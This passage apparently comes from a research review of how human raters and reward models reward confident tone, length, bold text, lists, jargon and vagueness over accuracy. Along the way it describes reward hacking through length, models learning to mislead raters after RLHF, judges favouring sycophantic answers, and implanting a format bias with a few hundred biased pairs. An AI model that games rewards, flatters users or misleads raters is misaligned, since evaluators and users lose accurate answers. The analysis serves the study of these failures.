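
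The short descriptions are also imprecise. PRISM's full list includes "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" at +5 points, and "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" at −8. These sound like the same feature but have opposite signs, so the descriptions must miss something that separates the responses.

The features also explain some datasets much better than others. In predicting raters' choices on LMArena, they achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so the table is missing most of what drove those raters' choices.

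The choice of prompts most limits what these results can show about accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might decide which response raters prefer and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore describe raters' taste on questions that often have no single right answer. They can't show whether a rater would choose a firm wrong answer over a hedged correct one.

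### Firm wording and missed errors

An older experiment addressed accuracy directly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, following instructions hidden from the raters. One instruction was to write in a cautious, defensive and uncertain manner, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Two others were to use simple words and to use complex, technical language.

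One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and a second group marked errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction | Reported by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
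| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found more errors in those than in the cautious or ordinary answers. Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at only about a tenth of it. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 answers per instruction, but the crowdworkers' figures are based on a larger sample.

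Crowdworkers reported errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, which suggests that a confident tone hides mistakes better than technical vocabulary does.

Answers perceived as more assertive also received higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), as did those perceived as more complex (0.53). Answers from models instructed to be cautious had the worst ratings, but this wasn't a clean test of hedges because the instruction also changed the content. Told to be cautious about a recipe for sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A reader who wanted the recipe had good reason to rate that answer poorly. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

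Hosking and colleagues saw early signs that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, though the models they compared differed in other ways as well.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Public votes provide far more data than a paid experiment, but no one controls how the responses differ. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, an analysis first posted in August 2024, tried to adjust for this statistically. The site normally ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one strength per chatbot in place of a score per response. Style control adds terms for style:

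P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + …)

Each s is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. The features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The difference in length is divided by the total length, so a 20-word difference counts as 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40 words, but only 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 words. Including these terms lowers the strength of a chatbot that wins mainly because it writes more.

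After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than any formatting feature. Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect of quality along with that of style.

The analysis did not include hedges, formality or refusals, although the same method could accommodate them. A follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), added emojis and emotional tone. A language model sorted responses into five tones, with "neutral" meaning calm, factual and unemotional. In Arena's published head-to-head results, neutral responses lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An official statement would normally count as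 neutral, so this is evidence that the site's voters do not generally prefer institutional prose. The pattern may partly reflect what users asked for, since enthusiasm suits a birthday poem better than an answer to a tax question.

People do seem to like political neutrality, which is different from an unemotional tone. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of responses on 30 political topics. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less left-leaning slant and reported greater satisfaction. That fits the PRISM results, which also come largely from contentious subjects.

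### Raters and checked facts

Few studies of raters include a check on the facts. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one of two long factual responses. Three annotators then chose the better response in each pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they did choose, they picked the more accurate response 77% of the time. Raters therefore do respond to accuracy, but they still chose the response with the inserted errors almost a quarter of the time, even with no deliberate difference in style.

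Voters in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) apparently gave credit for citations without checking the cited pages. The paper collected about 12,000 public votes on chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, an automated system checked whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Supporting citations made a response more likely to win (coefficient 0.285), and irrelevant citations had almost as large an effect (0.273).

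The results were different for scientists. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, gave them an hour of training, and had them vote on responses to questions about the scientific literature. The researchers favored responses with supporting citations (coefficient +0.155) and disfavored those with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154). They also favored longer responses, but less strongly (0.141) than voters in Chatbot Arena (0.25) or Search Arena (0.334).

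Length itself may not explain even this small preference for longer responses. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found no significant effect of length after also adjusting for how much unique content each response contained. The scientists preferred responses with more varied sources but fewer citations overall.

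SciArena does not establish that expertise removes the bias, because Zhao and colleagues also stripped out Markdown and standardized the format of the responses, and the questions were narrower. The type of question alone can make a large difference. In Search Arena, the public's preference for length was less than half as strong on simple factual lookups as it was overall (0.156 against 0.334).

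Scientists don't reject technical prose either. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, the top-ranked model, and listed precise professional terminology among its strengths. Common failures of other responses included skirting the main point and giving headlines without detail. These raters seem to have valued technical language when it conveyed something specific, and disliked vagueness.

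### Why might raters reward style?

One explanation is that readers can see at a glance that a response is confident or well organized, but may need several minutes to find a wrong date. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to use Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check both responses for seven kinds of error. The crowdworkers agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals, which are easy to spot.

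Other results support this explanation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares several labeling methods against human-verified labels. On objective questions, people matched the verified labels 81% of the time without AI tools and 87% with them. On subjective questions, where there is less to look up, the tools made almost no difference (76% and 77%). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people with only three to ten minutes per answer approved many wrong answers, and approved more of them after the model had gone through RLHF. But none of these studies gave raters more time or money and then measured whether their preference for style shrank, so the link between the difficulty of checking answers and stylistic bias is still partly an inference.

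Raters may also treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, an explanation with better experimental support. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the confidence and length of a model's explanations. People trusted an answer more when its explanation was worded more confidently or was longer, though the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured trust rather than preference, but raters have an obvious reason to choose answers they believe.

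Raters' first impressions of a response can affect their other judgments of it. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt. Raters should have marked these as irrelevant but not as factually wrong, but they also reported more factual errors in them. A pleasing style could similarly lead raters to report fewer factual errors, though this part of the experiment did not test style.

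A different explanation predicts that raters will favor vague answers, because vague claims are hard to prove wrong. "Several factors affect the outcome" contains no date or number that a rater could look up. Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers are indirect evidence against this explanation. They tended to be shorter, make fewer factual claims and contain fewer actual errors than ordinary answers, yet crowdworkers reported more errors in them. However, they also sounded unsure, and a vague answer can sound confident. A proper test would remove specific claims without changing how confident the answer sounds, and none of the experiments in this section did that.

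There is also direct evidence that instructions affect raters' preferences. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality ratings from people who had first checked for specific errors and from people who had not. The ratings from people who had checked were more closely tied to the errors in almost every category. Asking about accuracy first can therefore change which answers raters prefer. Guidelines such as OpenAI's request that raters reward epistemic humility could plausibly change preferences for hedged answers too, but this experiment did not test that.

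It is harder to tell how much of the variation between datasets comes from the instructions, the raters or the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the resulting features were very different. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed in tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's came from one model and differed mostly in what they recommended. Raters can only express a preference about caution if one response is more cautious than the other. Separating these influences would require showing the same pairs of responses to different groups of people under different instructions.

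## Do reward models favor long and heavily formatted answers?

Most of the reward models that researchers tested in 2023 and 2024 favored longer answers, bold text and lists. Some newer models still favor bold text but penalize padding, sometimes so heavily that they score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### Length and the early gains from RLHF

Developers noticed early on that chatbots wrote longer answers after RLHF, but largely dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether length explained most of the improvement from RLHF. They trained reward models and policies on three kinds of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, technical answers from Stack Exchange were paired, and the one with more upvotes won. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses,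 one under instructions that made it worse.

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers grouped answers from before and after RLHF by length, in ranges of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then measured how much the score rose within each group. If RLHF had improved the answers in other ways, answers of similar length should have scored higher afterwards.

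| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total rise in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model: normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: RLHF with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
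| Win rate: longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model, answers grew only to 120 tokens, and the share rose to 15%. Stack's higher share may be partly an artifact of the length limit, which left its answers little room to grow.

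The length-only reward replaced the reward model with a formula:

score = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as policies trained on a real reward model. The judges were language models used in place of human raters, and they may have favored length themselves. But that can't fully explain this result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight ordinary answers did worse than the length-trained policy's answers, despite being longer.

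The preference data only slightly favored longer responses, which won 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward model score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each training pair during training. For most pairs it stayed near zero, meaning that the reward model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had nearly always scored the longer response higher, even when the raters had chosen the shorter one. The model had apparently learned from a small set of easy pairs to use length as a shortcut. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that length gets too much weight because a single score can represent length more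 easily than conciseness.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) extended the question to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They first counted how often different formats appeared in the chosen and rejected responses of several datasets. The human choices below are votes from Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers, and UltraFeedback is a training dataset that GPT-4 labeled.

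| Chosen / rejected responses | Human votes | GPT-4, AlpacaEval | GPT-4, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| With bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| With a list | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| With an exclamation mark | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
| With an opening such as "Sure" | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 10.9% / 11.7% |
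| With an emoji | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 1.1% / 1.0% |
| With a link | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 3.2% / 2.3% |

People and GPT-4 both tended to choose longer responses with more bold text and lists, and GPT-4's preference for bold text on AlpacaEval was much stronger. The gaps are smaller in UltraFeedback, possibly because GPT-4 graded those responses on four qualities, such as truthfulness, before the totals were compared. All of these figures are correlations. AlpacaEval covers 258 language models of very different ability, so the apparent preference for bold text may partly reflect better models using more of it.

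The second test is closer to an experiment. Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers with each format, removed the format, and had seven models compare the two versions. The table shows how often the formatted version won for six of the models, counting a tie as half a win. The first three models in the table give each answer a score, and the other three compare two answers directly.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | "Sure" opening |
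|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |

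All six models favored bold text. The three scoring models also favored answers without exclamation marks, and two of them strongly favored answers without emojis, so the formatting they favored resembles that of a business report. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favored every format, including exclamation marks and emojis, which doesn't fit a preference for institutional prose.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

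Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result. How often people prefer the changed answer would be a better benchmark, but no people judged these pairs. Even so, 98% looks too high for a change that adds no information.

Formatting can also reverse a judgment about content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about a building's shadow. It preferred the one with more rigorous notation, but switched to the other after researchers put that solution's key terms in bold. Formatting outweighed a modest difference in quality here, but the example doesn't show whether it would outweigh an error.

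### Implanting a format bias

Zhang and colleagues also asked how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every response with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs of the same answer with and without formatting, always labeling the formatted one as the winner. They trained a new reward model on each mixture.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
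|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong bias, probably because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, so the reward model could only reduce its loss by learning the format. The cleaned dataset made the bias easier to learn because it contained no pairs in which an answer with bold text lost. An ordinary dataset has such pairs, so creating the same bias might take a larger number of biased pairs.

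The researchers then used these reward models to select answers and train language models. In best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B-it, a chatbot that already used a lot of formatting, a reward model biased toward bold text and lists raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Even the reward model trained without added biased pairs increased both shares.

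Training had a larger effect, especially when it was online. In offline training, the policy writes all its answers at the start, and the reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt. In online training, the policy writes new answers as it learns. If bold answers win the first round, the second round contains more of them, and the reward model can reward the habit again. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using a starting model that rarely used bold text:

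| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Online DPO tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, while accuracy on grade-school math rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%. Some of the higher win rate may reflect better answers to everyday requests, which a math test doesn't measure. But GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, and the win rate is adjusted for length and not formatting, so some of the increase may be credit for bold text and lists.

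### Newer models and the penalty for padding

The math experiment by Fein and colleagues, described earlier, produced the results below for five reward models. The first two result columns show how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last two show the correlation between length and score among 64 ordinary answers to the same prompt, for open-ended requests and for math.

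| Reward model | Concise correct wins | Padded correct wins | Length correlation, open-ended | Length correlation, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 | +0.02 |

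DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so its 83.7% score on padded solutions reflects a preference for length. It would presumably have favored a padded wrong solution just as readily. The four newer models prefer shorter solutions. Padding alone made the AllenAI model switch from the correct solution to the wrong one on at least a quarter of the questions.

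Preferring the concise correct solution to the padded one would be reasonable, since the padding adds little. A good reward model should follow this order:

r(concise correct) ≥ r(padded correct) > r(wrong)

The newer models often violate the second inequality. However, a fairly small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the padded versions. If it introduced mistakes, some of the lower scores were justified.

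The newer models seem to penalize extreme padding of a simple solution rather than length in general. The last two columns show almost no relationship between length and score for these models on math, and a slight preference for length in the three Skywork models on open-ended requests. On RewardBench 2, scores rose with length for all five models, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer ones and 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those correlations pool many kinds of prompts, so they partly reflect that some questions call for longer answers.

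### How curated data could reverse the bias

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. The procedure in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests how this might happen. Human annotators verify a set of labels, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. The developers then find the verified pairs that the current reward model gets wrong, and for each one they add as many as eight pairs with similar prompts and similar requirements for a good answer. They repeat this for eight rounds. If an early version of the model overrates long answers, many of its mistakes will involve questions that call for short ones, so the added pairs will tend to involve such questions too.

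A simple calculation shows how that could go too far. Suppose a reward model could detect only which of two answers is longer. The length bonus that best fits the data would be

bonus = log(pairs the longer answer wins / pairs the longer answer loses)

If the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 pairs, the bonus would be log(600/400), or +0.41. If developers then added 400 pairs in which the shorter answer won, the bonus would fall to log(600/800), or −0.29, becoming a penalty even if every added label were correct.

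In 2023, Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between length and reward score fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack. On RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the data does not have a predictable effect.

Nobody has tested the explanation by training the newer models with and without the curated data. The three Skywork models also share one training procedure, so the four newer models represent only two procedures.

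### Formatting in a newer model

Wang and colleagues found that the model listed above as Skywork-Llama-8B favors bold text on varied prompts, and also lists on how-to guides. They instructed the language models that added each format to keep the answer's length, tone, facts and other formatting the same.

The preference for bold text remains, but the preference for padding has disappeared, at least in this model. The preference for lists is easier to defend because it appeared only on how-to guides. The check included no human choices, so it can't show whether the reward model favors lists more than readers would.

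This may also explain an apparent conflict with RM-Bench, where the same model did somewhat worse when the wrong answer was more polished than the right one. The model may reward the extra detail and Markdown in those answers even though it penalizes plain padding.

### When is a longer answer better?

A longer answer deserves a higher score when the extra words help the reader. Naming the capital of Australia takes one word, but helping someone fix a failing program may take an explanation, a corrected version and a warning about side effects. Even a reward model that ignored length would tend to score the longer answer higher in the second case, because it contains more of what the user needs.

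The length-only experiment supports this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the length-trained policy did better than longer answers chosen only for their length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, even rewarding length alone can lead to more informative answers. Consistent with this, length had no significant effect on scientists' votes in SciArena once Hou and colleagues adjusted for the amount of unique content.

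### What the reversal means for older findings

DeBERTa and the models that Singhal and colleagues trained favor long answers, but the AllenAI model does not favor them on padded math. The findings from 2023 and 2024 can help explain why chatbots of that period wrote such long answers. They are weak evidence about a chatbot trained with a newer reward model, and none of these studies tested the private reward models that the largest AI companies use.

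The older bias has not disappeared. The Gemma baseline from 2026 did much worse on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was more polished. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the biases it tries to correct.

Subtracting points for every extra word would reduce DeBERTa's preference for padding but make the AllenAI model choose short wrong answers even more often. Developers therefore need to measure their own reward model's bias, on the kinds of prompts they plan to use, before they correct it.

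## Do reward models favor formal, technical and vague wording?

In the main controlled test of vagueness, reward models scored the vaguer answer higher more often than not, while people mostly preferred the specific one. The same reward models were roughly neutral about jargon, which people disliked. Evidence on formality is much more limited because most experiments on it also changed something else, such as warmth or dialect.

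### Five features, seven models

The vagueness and jargon results come from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested four reward models trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each of five features, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and turned its answers into counterfactual pairs.

The researchers tested length, lists and jargon with ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena. To test sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, they generated questions that contain an opinion, such as one that calls modern art lazy. Good answers to scientific questions have to be specific, so the researchers tested vagueness with 100 questions about language-processing research, 78 of them written by people.

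| Feature | Skew rate, reward models | Skew rate, people | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same | 13–15% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 41% |

The reward model figures are averages over the four models. The miscalibration rate averages 39.4% across the five features, and the upper limit for length follows from that average.

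On vagueness and jargon, the reward models predicted people's choices no better than a coin flip, which would disagree with the human majority on about half of the pairs. They did well on lists. They picked the list version about nine times in ten, but so did people, so the high skew rate is not a sign of bias.

In the jargon row, the reward models chose the plain version slightly more often than the jargon version, so on average they gave no bonus for technical wording. Their error was that they did not penalize jargon as people did. Training a policy on such scores would do little to add jargon or to remove the jargon it already uses. The average could also hide differences between models, since two that favor jargon and two that disfavor it could produce the same figure.

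The LLM judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also picked the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

### What a winning vague answer looks like

One research question was how the field has studied clarification questions, which a chatbot asks when a request is ambiguous. The specific answer names two families of language models, BERT and GPT, and describes training networks on dialogues that contain ambiguity. The vague answer calls the subject "a multifaceted research area" and puts a general phrase or two under headings such as "Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications" and "Prospective Trajectories". Most human raters preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

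The vague answer reads like a strategy document, but the published excerpt contains no hedges. The experiment compares many broad claims with a few detailed ones, so it can't show how a reward model would react to "possibly" or "I'm not sure".

The vague answer is also formatted as a bulleted list with a heading for each point, while the specific one is written in paragraphs. The same reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of the list pairs, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may come from the list format. A single example can't show how often the formats differed this way, but an instruction to mention many aspects of a topic could easily lead to a list. Rewriting both versions as plain paragraphs would show whether the preference for vagueness remains without the difference in format.

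Nobody checked the accuracy of the answers separately. This matters more for the specific versions, because GPT-4o had to go deeper into one aspect of the research literature and could have invented a finding. If a reward model scored the vague answer higher because the specific one contained an invented finding, it would be right to do so. This probably explains few of the cases, since the raters were researchers in the field and still preferred the specific versions, but they judged which answer was better overall and didn't verify each claim.

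The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude from the result. A user who asks how a research problem has been studied wants names and methods, but one who asks what to think about before moving abroad may prefer a broad overview. A reward model that favored a broad overview for the second question would match the user's preference.

For jargon, GPT-4o was instructed to use terminology suited to a technically proficient audience. The raters, however, were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom who judged answers to everyday questions and earned $1 for a task of three or four minutes. Their dislike of jargon is good evidence about general readers, but it may not hold for specialists. The scientists who voted in SciArena seemed to count precise terminology as a strength.

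### From training data to reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models can turn small imbalances like these into strong preferences.

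The study compared people with reward models by correlating how much more of a feature one response had with whether that response won. A negative correlation means that the response with more of the feature tends to lose. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people judging the same rewritten pairs. For length alone, it was +0.67 for the reward model and −0.09 for people.

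These features predict the reward model's choices better than people's, but the disagreement is larger than that suggests, because the reward model leans toward the features and people lean slightly against them. Weakening the reward model's preference, even to zero, would still leave a gap. If the averages were +0.36 for the reward model and +0.12 for people, its preference would be a stronger version of people's, and cutting it to a third would bring the two into line.

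The averages are crude, however. They combine lists, which people liked, with jargon, which they didn't.

The idea of amplified imbalances fits some features better than others:

- For lists, the preference grew from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the reward models. But people also chose lists about that often when the list was the main difference, so the reward models ended up closer to human taste than the raw training figures were.
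- For jargon, there is little sign of amplification. The reward models' 47.5% is a bit below the 54.4% in the training data. The training data may simply have given the models no reason to learn that people dislike jargon itself.
- For vagueness and length, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs. An imbalance in the labels therefore can't easily explain why the reward models favored both. For length, the shortcut that Singhal and colleagues found, in which a reward model learns mostly from a small set of easy pairs, is a plausible alternative.

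This evidence is all correlational. A direct test would train the same reward model on data with and without the imbalance, as Zhang and colleagues did for bold text. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced several of the preferences by training the models further on corrective pairs, which shows that data can change a preference but not where the preference came from.

### When false detail wins

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that adding specific details to a bad answer can help it win, which suggests that reward models don't simply favor vagueness. Their benchmark starts from pairs of responses that human annotators have compared. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both responses, adding specific details, numbers and complex terms to the worse one and removing them from the better one. They kept the 362 pairs in which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro,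 confirmed that the better response was still better. In the paper's example, a wrong answer to a question about decimals becomes more persuasive by claiming that 0.110 is exactly "0.20 greater than 0.90".

The measure is the share of a reward model's originally correct choices that become wrong after the rewriting.

| Reward model | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7.8% |
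| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 14.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 18.9% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 38.2% |

The fourth model in the table was also one of the four in the vagueness experiment. As a group, those four favored broad answers over detailed ones, yet spurious detail reversed nearly a fifth of this model's correct choices. The model may reward answers that look thorough, whether they list many topics or include a precise-looking number. That would explain both results, but neither experiment tested it.

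The roughly 8% figures for the two newest Skywork models may be mostly noise, because any rewriting will change some close decisions. Across all nine features that Zhou and colleagues tested on the Llama version, 288 choices changed from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance. The 38% figure for the weakest model is much less likely to be noise, but it may not be due to jargon alone, because the rewriting added numbers and other details as well as technical terms.

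### How much direct evidence is there on formality?

Very little research directly tests whether reward models favor formal, technical or vague wording. The closest test compares warm answers with cold ones and treats coldness as roughly equivalent to formality. It covers 24 questions, two trained reward models and four LLM judges.

That test comes from *EVALUESTEER*, a benchmark by Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025). Its questions come from the PRISM conversations and concern personal values, such as whether family is important. For each question, GPT-4o wrote answers that take opposing positions, then rewrote them in 16 styles, one for every combination of verbose or concise, easy or hard to read, confident or unsure, and warm or cold. Because every combination is included, a preference for cold answers can't be due to a difference in the requested length.

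When given no information about the user, the models tended to choose verbose, cold and hard-to-read answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. Ghate and colleagues are inconsistent about how many models share the other preferences. In their results, they describe all six models as favoring cold and difficult answers, but in their discussion they call those preferences significant only for some. On confidence, they single out GPT-4.1 Mini in the results but count five of the six models in the discussion.

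Even a clear preference for cold answers would not show that reward models favor formal ones, because a curt text message is cold without being formal. Reading difficulty is another indirect sign of formality, since formal prose tends to have longer words and sentences, but an answer may also be difficult because its ideas are more complicated.

People also didn't judge these pairs, so the benchmark can't show that the models favor cold answers more than people do. The questions come from PRISM, whose raters gave neutral and formal responses a 9-point advantage. A reward model that favors a formal tone might therefore be correctly predicting what its users prefer on this kind of question.

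In another part of the benchmark, the researchers gave each model a profile of a user's values and preferred style, then had it choose between an answer that matched only the values and one that matched only the style. The models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 for Skywork-Qwen, one of the trained reward models. The preferred style could be formal or informal, so this is evidence that wording can outweigh content, but not that models favor formality.

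### Two reasons for caution

An apparent preference for formal prose can disappear after controlling for other differences, such as length. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that only language models picked out of 110 documents with those that only human readers picked. The models at first seemed to prefer an encyclopedic style, because the two groups of sentences differed in features such as defining verbs and multiple clauses. But when the researchers compared sentences of similar length and position in the documents, none of the 11 features differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Picking sentences is a different task from scoring answers, but a reward model study could also mistake an effect of length for a preference for formality, since formal versions of an answer are often longer.

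A reward can also favor direct, simple wording. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model learned to argue about moral dilemmas from a reward it supplied itself. Of all the style features measured, this reward most favored verbs of obligation, such as "must", and the model's answers became more direct, with shorter and simpler sentences. A model that rewards its own moral arguments is an unusual case, so this is weak evidence about reward models fitted to human choices.

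### Can reward models follow a request for plain or formal language?

A default preference for formality would do less harm if reward models dropped it whenever a user asked for something else. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on this ability. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 prompts. The answers varied on five scales, including formality (casual to highly formal) and technicality (layman's terms to highly specialized). For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt to which it was the most suitable of the four. For example, a terse, highly formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

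With this design, a fixed preference for one style would score no better than chance. The benchmark compares each pair of the four answers twice, once under the prompt that suits the more formal answer and once under the prompt that suits the more casual one. A reward model that always scored the more formal answer higher would be right the first time and wrong the second, so its accuracy would be exactly 50%. It would also pick the best of the four answers only 25% of the time, because it would pick the same answer under all four prompts.

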